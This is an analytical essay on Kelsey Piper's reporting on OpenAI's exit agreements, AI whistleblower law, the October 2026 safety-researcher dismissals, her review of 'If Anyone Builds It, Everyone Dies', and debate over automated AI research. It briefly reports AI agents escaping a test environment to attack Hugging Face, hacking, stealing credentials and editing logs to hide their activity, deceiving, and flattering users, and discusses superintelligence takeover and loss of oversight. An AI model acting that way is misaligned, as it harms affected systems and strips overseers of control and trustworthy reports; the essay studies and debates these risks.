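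Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that his company had also used non-disparagement clauses, routinely putting them in severance agreements. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The timing suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted the change, though McCandlish did not say so.

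Also in July, news broke that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law. The whistleblowers' lawyers summarised the complaint in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that OpenAI made people keep the agreements secret and give up government whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make it tell all past and current employees about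 their rights.

The release Piper published had an exception for complaints to government agencies, so the first allegation must either concern other agreements or rest on an argument that this exception was too narrow. The allegation about secrecy fits the release much better.

The SEC would not tell Business Insider whether a complaint existed, and no penalty seems to have followed. Piper's role in the complaint is also uncertain. The whistleblowers had their own documents, but in their letter to the SEC they mentioned "public disclosures" of the contracts and argued that the agency should act even if OpenAI was already making reforms.

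Her influence on Congress is easier to trace. Schatz and his colleagues cited her second article when they asked about non-disparagement, and Warren and Trahan cited her first. Senator Chuck Grassley, who also wrote to Altman that August, relied on the SEC complaint, the open letter and The Washington Post.

### The declaration about Altman

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court in California to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The group included Kokotajlo, Saunders and two others who had signed the open letter by name. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accuses it of betraying its non-profit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that the former employees' brief also accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots.

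One of the twelve, Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including his commitment to OpenAI's charter.

This is a serious accusation from a former employee who had a financial reason to keep quiet. Markov told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. But he had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The passages Goldman quoted give Markov's judgement of Altman and do not describe a meeting or message in which Altman learned of the threat to equity, so they add little to the evidence of the signatures. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, and said only that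 its non-profit "isn't going anywhere".

The twelve mainly objected to OpenAI's plan to restructure, and would have done so without Piper's reporting. Markov's accusation depends much more on her work, because the agreements became a public test of Altman's honesty only after she published them.

### What the law protects

American law still gives limited protection to an AI employee who warns of a danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Laws for private-sector workers generally apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and had warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them.

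California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some warnings of this kind. Companies that develop the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a "catastrophic" risk, or use a contract to stop them. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53's safety rules. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and only when they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not protect contractors or people who take their concerns to a newspaper.

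The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar, requiring an employee to reasonably believe there was a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would protect reports made inside the company as well as to the government. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration, which OpenAI's exit agreement required. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly the same protections and extended them to contractors.

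The proposal was still not law that autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. California's law, SB 53, may not be secure either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft would override state AI laws for three years. Whether SB 53's whistleblower protections survived would depend on the draft's final wording.

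Even together, these measures would not have banned OpenAI's old non-disparagement clause. They mainly protect people who report a danger to officials or managers, but Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise the company in public.

Piper's influence on the legislation is indirect. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for the legislation with Kokotajlo's choice, and they link to her first article. But Grassley (2024) told Altman that he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade.

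### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's next major dispute with its safety staff was over confidential information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation. Some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

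A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company answered on X. Without giving details, it said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals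 would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

Piper could settle the main facts about the exit agreements by publishing them, because the threat was in writing. The October dispute depends on what the researchers sent, what permission the researchers had and what OpenAI's policies said, and Chan's report does not settle any of these. A company also has a much better reason to protect confidential information than to forbid criticism. Even the people who signed the 2024 open letter accepted that employees should protect trade secrets, though they also wanted employees to be free to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR fits that description, but SB 53 would not clearly protect someone who took concerns there, because METR is not a government agency.

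Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In the October case, OpenAI's explanation is too vague for outsiders to check, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found.

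Piper's articles did not cause the dismissals, but they may have let the three talk about them more freely, because a former employee who had signed the 2024 release would have risked their equity by posting what Balesni posted.

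## Piper's views on superintelligence and regulation

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build superintelligence, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. Piper has donated to the institute in the past, and she knows and likes Yudkowsky and has argued with him about AI for years. In her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she agreed with about half of the book and complained that she had to reconstruct much of its argument herself.

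### The book's five premises

Piper found three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares state and defend, and two that they rely on but hardly defend.

| Premise | How fully the book defends it | Piper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to | At length | True |
| It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect | At length | Uncertain |
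| All existing plans to prevent this will clearly fail | At length | Not proven |
| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own | Barely | Not proven |
| It makes no sense to wait for more warning signs | Barely | Not proven |

Piper explained her agreement with the first premise by describing young children. They lie to one parent about what the other said because they do not realise that parents text each other. They are astounded when a parent works out what happened in the garage from a pool of superglue on the floor and more on a five-year-old's hands. They can take advantage of an adult's inattention, but they cannot build a trap that would hold an adult because they do not know what that would take. Piper thought people who tried to deceive or imprison a superintelligence would be in the same position.

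Yudkowsky and Soares compare a modern army with one from the 1800s, and humans with other animals. Piper preferred to compare a parent with a small child, because that gap is already wide enough, though much narrower than the gap between a human and a tiger.

Her comparison works better for deception than for power. Parents also own the house, control the money and are physically stronger, while a new AI would start out on hardware that people own and can switch off. Piper partly answered this objection by arguing separately that people would not stick to a good containment plan even if they had one. The United States was failing to keep its most valuable chips out of China, and people everywhere were already pasting text from AI systems into their own computers and running it unsupervised, so an AI that needed human help could probably get it.

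On the second premise, Piper still thought, as in 2018, that an AI could kill people without being hostile to them, for instance by using the oxygen in the atmosphere for something else. People would survive only if the AI wanted to protect them, so much depends on whether developers can make it want that. She thought their current methods were clearly not good enough. OpenAI kept adjusting how much ChatGPT flattered its users, and some chatbots had discouraged suicidal young people from seeking help. But chatbots answer four every time they are asked for two plus two, so training does make some behaviour reliable. Piper was unsure both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough.

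The arithmetic example offers limited reassurance because developers can retrain a model that gets two plus two wrong, but have no safe way to check how a model would behave once it was able to overpower them.

According to Piper, most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about whether a superintelligence needs goals of its own. Critics expect a much better version of ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer or invent cheap clean energy without forming long-term plans. Few expect to build a hostile machine and then outwit it. Piper herself guessed that current projects would produce AI that was superintelligent in some respects but far from a general superintelligence.

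But she also gave good reasons to doubt that companies would stop at a better ChatGPT. They wanted "AI employees" that act independently, and they were spending billions of dollars to improve agents that could already run vending machines and organise events, though badly. Even if someone could build a brilliant machine that only answered questions, companies would still have a commercial reason to build machines that act independently. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore need to show only that somebody is likely to build a superintelligence with goals, not that one without goals is impossible.

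Piper once wrote that she accepted the book's title, meaning that everybody would die if anyone built a general superintelligence, and that she was betting against anyone succeeding. The first claim is stronger than her own judgments support, because someone who is unsure whether developers can shape an AI's goals should also be unsure whether everybody would die.

### Whether to wait for proof

Many of the people Yudkowsky persuaded to worry about AI now audit companies, monitor models or study how they work. They hope to confirm or refute the worst predictions as AI becomes more powerful, and say they will support strict regulation if those predictions prove right. Yudkowsky thinks most of them are attempting the impossible. Piper compared the dispute to the one between centrist and progressive Democrats, and counted herself among the centrists.

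Piper relayed Yudkowsky's argument against waiting, which uses an analogy to a plane. If you think a plane has an even chance of crashing on takeoff, you keep it grounded while engineers test whether the fault is real.

The argument holds even at lower odds, since no airline would fly a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. But it holds only if grounding the plane does little harm and everyone knows when it is about to take off. Stopping AI could do a lot of harm, because it would delay the medical advances described in *The costs of caution*. Companies can also build several more generations of models before any of them is superintelligent, and researchers learn from each one. Piper pointed out that researchers had come to understand AI deception much better by catching existing models deceiving.

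Yudkowsky and Soares think the world has already had plenty of warning signs. Piper agreed that nobody could safely wait for proof if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she thought that premise was the weakest part of their case. She wanted more evidence and doubted that it was already too late to wait for it. Yet she also wrote that she was not sure there would be any advance warning, and that rushing ahead in those circumstances was insane. Her position is therefore closer to theirs than her irritation with the book suggests.

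### Her case for forbidding it

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Governments would account for every data centre so that nobody could build one in secret. Piper doubted that the world would turn down the wealth AI researchers promise unless it had proof that superintelligence was possible, close and impossible to control.

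Piper still wanted the government to forbid companies to build superintelligence. She also wanted to stop them from telling investors that they were building it while assuring Congress that regulation was premature. She wanted the United States to work with other countries so that nobody else built it. She proposed this as a platform for a 2028 presidential candidate, under the slogan that no company has the right to hand humanity's future to AIs.

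Her doubts about a ban do not undermine her argument for one, because people can be right to demand a law that they do not expect to get. The argument also does not require companies to be close to succeeding. If a company announces that it is attempting something that could kill everyone, the public has good reason to stop it even if it will probably fail. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, Piper wrote, nobody would spend much time wondering whether it was overselling its progress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written that superintelligence was "now in sight". Altman had written that the first step was to solve alignment, but Piper found nothing in his essay to indicate that OpenAI would do so before building superintelligence.

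The comparison with nuclear weapons is less useful for writing the law. Inspectors can recognise a weapons programme partly by its materials, but a company trying to build superintelligence uses much the same chips, staff and training methods as one improving a commercial chatbot. Piper wanted commercial chatbots to remain useful, but in the review, she did not say how a regulator should tell the two kinds of company apart. A ban on "superintelligence" with no earlier threshold might take effect only when it was too late to enforce.

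Her remark about chip sales to China also counts against her proposal. If the American government is too disorganised to follow a containment plan, it may also be too disorganised to negotiate and police a treaty. A treaty would at least be easier for governments than containment, since they would have to find large data centres but would not have to outwit the AI running inside them.

Piper thought the public let companies continue only because it did not know what they intended. Her evidence is mixed. She cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. People can worry about AI without knowing that companies are trying to build superintelligence, but concern alone does not seem to produce a ban. Yudkowsky thinks campaigners fail because they demand too little, as when they say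 that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. Piper wrote that she had no idea who was right about public opinion.

OpenAI's exit agreements gave Piper good reason to distrust the company's assurances, but she does not dismiss everything it offers. In *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, Mowshowitz criticised her for welcoming a spending pledge by the OpenAI foundation. He calculated that the foundation had pledged less than 1 per cent of its value for 2026, mostly for causes unrelated to the dangers of superintelligence. He thought she was pleased only because she had expected nothing.

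### The plan to automate AI research

About a year after the review, Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, discussed how companies expect to reach superintelligence. She published the essay on 8 September, after the attack on Hugging Face. She wrote that the companies were planning to hand AI development over to AI, which would leave people supervising less of it, although readers might expect them to respond to such incidents by supervising the next models more closely.

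Piper began by arguing that AI companies were mainly trying to automate their own jobs, although the public thinks of them as makers of consumer products. OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that "the vast majority" of his company's work was internal software engineering.

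Those jobs include training a large new model, which costs perhaps a billion dollars, and then refining it. ChatGPT and Claude already write much of the code for this work and are moderately competent research assistants. Anthropic wrote that it was delegating "a growing share of AI development" to AI systems. OpenAI announced that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

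Piper also argues that because the companies hope to run far more AI systems doing research than people could watch, they would have to rely on AI to tell them what was going on in their own data centres. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written two days earlier that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He also had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

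Piper then described the job of a person in charge of research at that stage. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the work, and the person reads an AI-written report on the most powerful models ever made. The next report arrives almost before the person has finished the first. Each new model speeds up the work on its successor until, according to the AI's summary, two years of research takes two weeks. If GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9 came out a year apart and each was only noticeably better than the last, society would have time to adapt and pass laws, but the companies' plan would take that time away.

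The company statements support most of these steps but not quite her title. OpenAI and Anthropic say they intend to automate research, and Piper notes that both acknowledge risks, but neither says it intends to lose control. That conclusion is Piper's, and it depends on her claim that people cannot supervise research they no longer have time to read. The claim is plausible, and Pachocki's remark supports it. But companies could run fewer agents, or make them wait for human approval at important points, and accept slower progress.

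She also gave the timetable loosely. She called this the plan for "next spring", which would be spring 2027, but the OpenAI announcement she quoted gives a date a year later.

Piper wanted regulation of "the people spending billions to build a machine god", as she put it in the subtitle. She was convinced that the public would try to stop the companies if it understood their plans. The outside audits she had favoured in 2023 would be much harder in the world she now described, because an auditor might still be testing one model when the company had moved on to the next.

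### How her expectations changed

Piper described existing AI very differently in the two pieces. In the review, she called current systems "not very smart" and worse than most people at many specific tasks. A year later, she opened by listing what they could do, including carrying out elaborate hacks, stealing credentials and editing logs to conceal their own activity, sometimes without being asked.

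It is less clear that Piper had changed her mind about whether anyone would build a general superintelligence. In 2025 she bet against it. In September 2026 she mostly reported what the companies expected to happen "if all goes according to schedule", and she could have done so while still thinking they would miss the schedule. But she no longer wrote as though they would most likely fail, and she wanted people to act before knowing whether the companies would succeed.

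The September essay also bears on her main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. She had thought they failed to show that a company might reach superintelligence suddenly, and recursive self-improvement is one way that could happen. But the companies have announced the plan and given a date for part of it, which is a kind of advance warning that governments could act on before a superintelligence appears.

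### Whether an intelligence explosion is near

Most critics who have written about this since September are responding to the general view that AI research will soon outpace people, not to Piper herself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that no such explosion is imminent. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that people worried about AI safety should organise their discussions around the question.

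The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the most detailed objections, in response to an Anthropic chart of how much work the company delegates to AI. He argued that people conflate several things. A company can delegate tasks without fully automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress need not become recursive self-improvement, which in turn need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

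Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all of a company's code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are much better off. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can give it to an AI, but somebody still has to do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He also thinks research could suffer if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

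This is a strong reply to Piper's use of the company figures. A 100-fold rise in the share of computing used for coding measures how much OpenAI uses AI and does not show that its research is 100 times faster.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) described some direct evidence about speed from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with code, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio was suspicious of the estimate because Anthropic had commissioned the report, had redacted the most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars.

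Even if the estimate is accurate, progress at Anthropic had only roughly doubled in speed, while Piper's scenario of two years of work in two weeks would require going about 52 times faster. The doubling makes it hard to claim that AI contributes nothing to AI research, but it cannot show whether the speed will keep rising or level off when people become the bottleneck.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defended his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 against readers who said they saw nothing like that from AI in their own jobs. His view is useful because he shares some of their doubts. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and he thinks it naive to suppose that GPT-6 could automate all office work. The weaknesses of current models are therefore not enough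 to predict what later models will do. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that some AI pioneers and executives are worried too, and warn that the world is not ready for a rapid explosion.

Piper's case for regulation does not depend entirely on whether Naam is wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any intelligence explosion, and companies could lose track of what their AI systems are doing even at today's speed of progress. If Naam is right, governments have more time to write good rules, and Piper's case for urgency is weaker.

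Narayanan is also surprisingly close to her on policy. He thinks people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they oversee the process at enough points. Fully closed-loop self-improvement, with no people involved, could end that control. He considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself or the amount of computing power a company uses, and he credits OpenAI with some doubts about going that far. His proposal would fill the gap in Piper's ban. A regulator would struggle to tell whether a model was about to become superintelligent, but could check whether people still approved the important decisions about how a company trained the next one. The regulator would also have to check that those people understood what they were approving.

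### If the technology works

In a later essay, "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?", Piper imagined that AI makes the world a hundred or even a thousand times richer and harms no one, and she still thought most people might have little to look forward to. She wanted people to use such powerful technology to build a world they would be eager to live in, not one to which they were "unhappily resigned". The writer Richard Hanania (2026) answered her directly in *Humans Were Never in Control*. He called her a good journalist but found the essay annoying, and told people like her to stop demanding the impossible.

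He has a point if Piper was demanding that humanity plan its whole future. Nobody planned the industrial revolution, and most people who lived through it had little say in how it went. But her demand in the review was narrower. Governments already decide whether a company may open a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug, without controlling the course of history. Piper wanted them to make the same kind of decision about superintelligence before a few companies made it for everyone.
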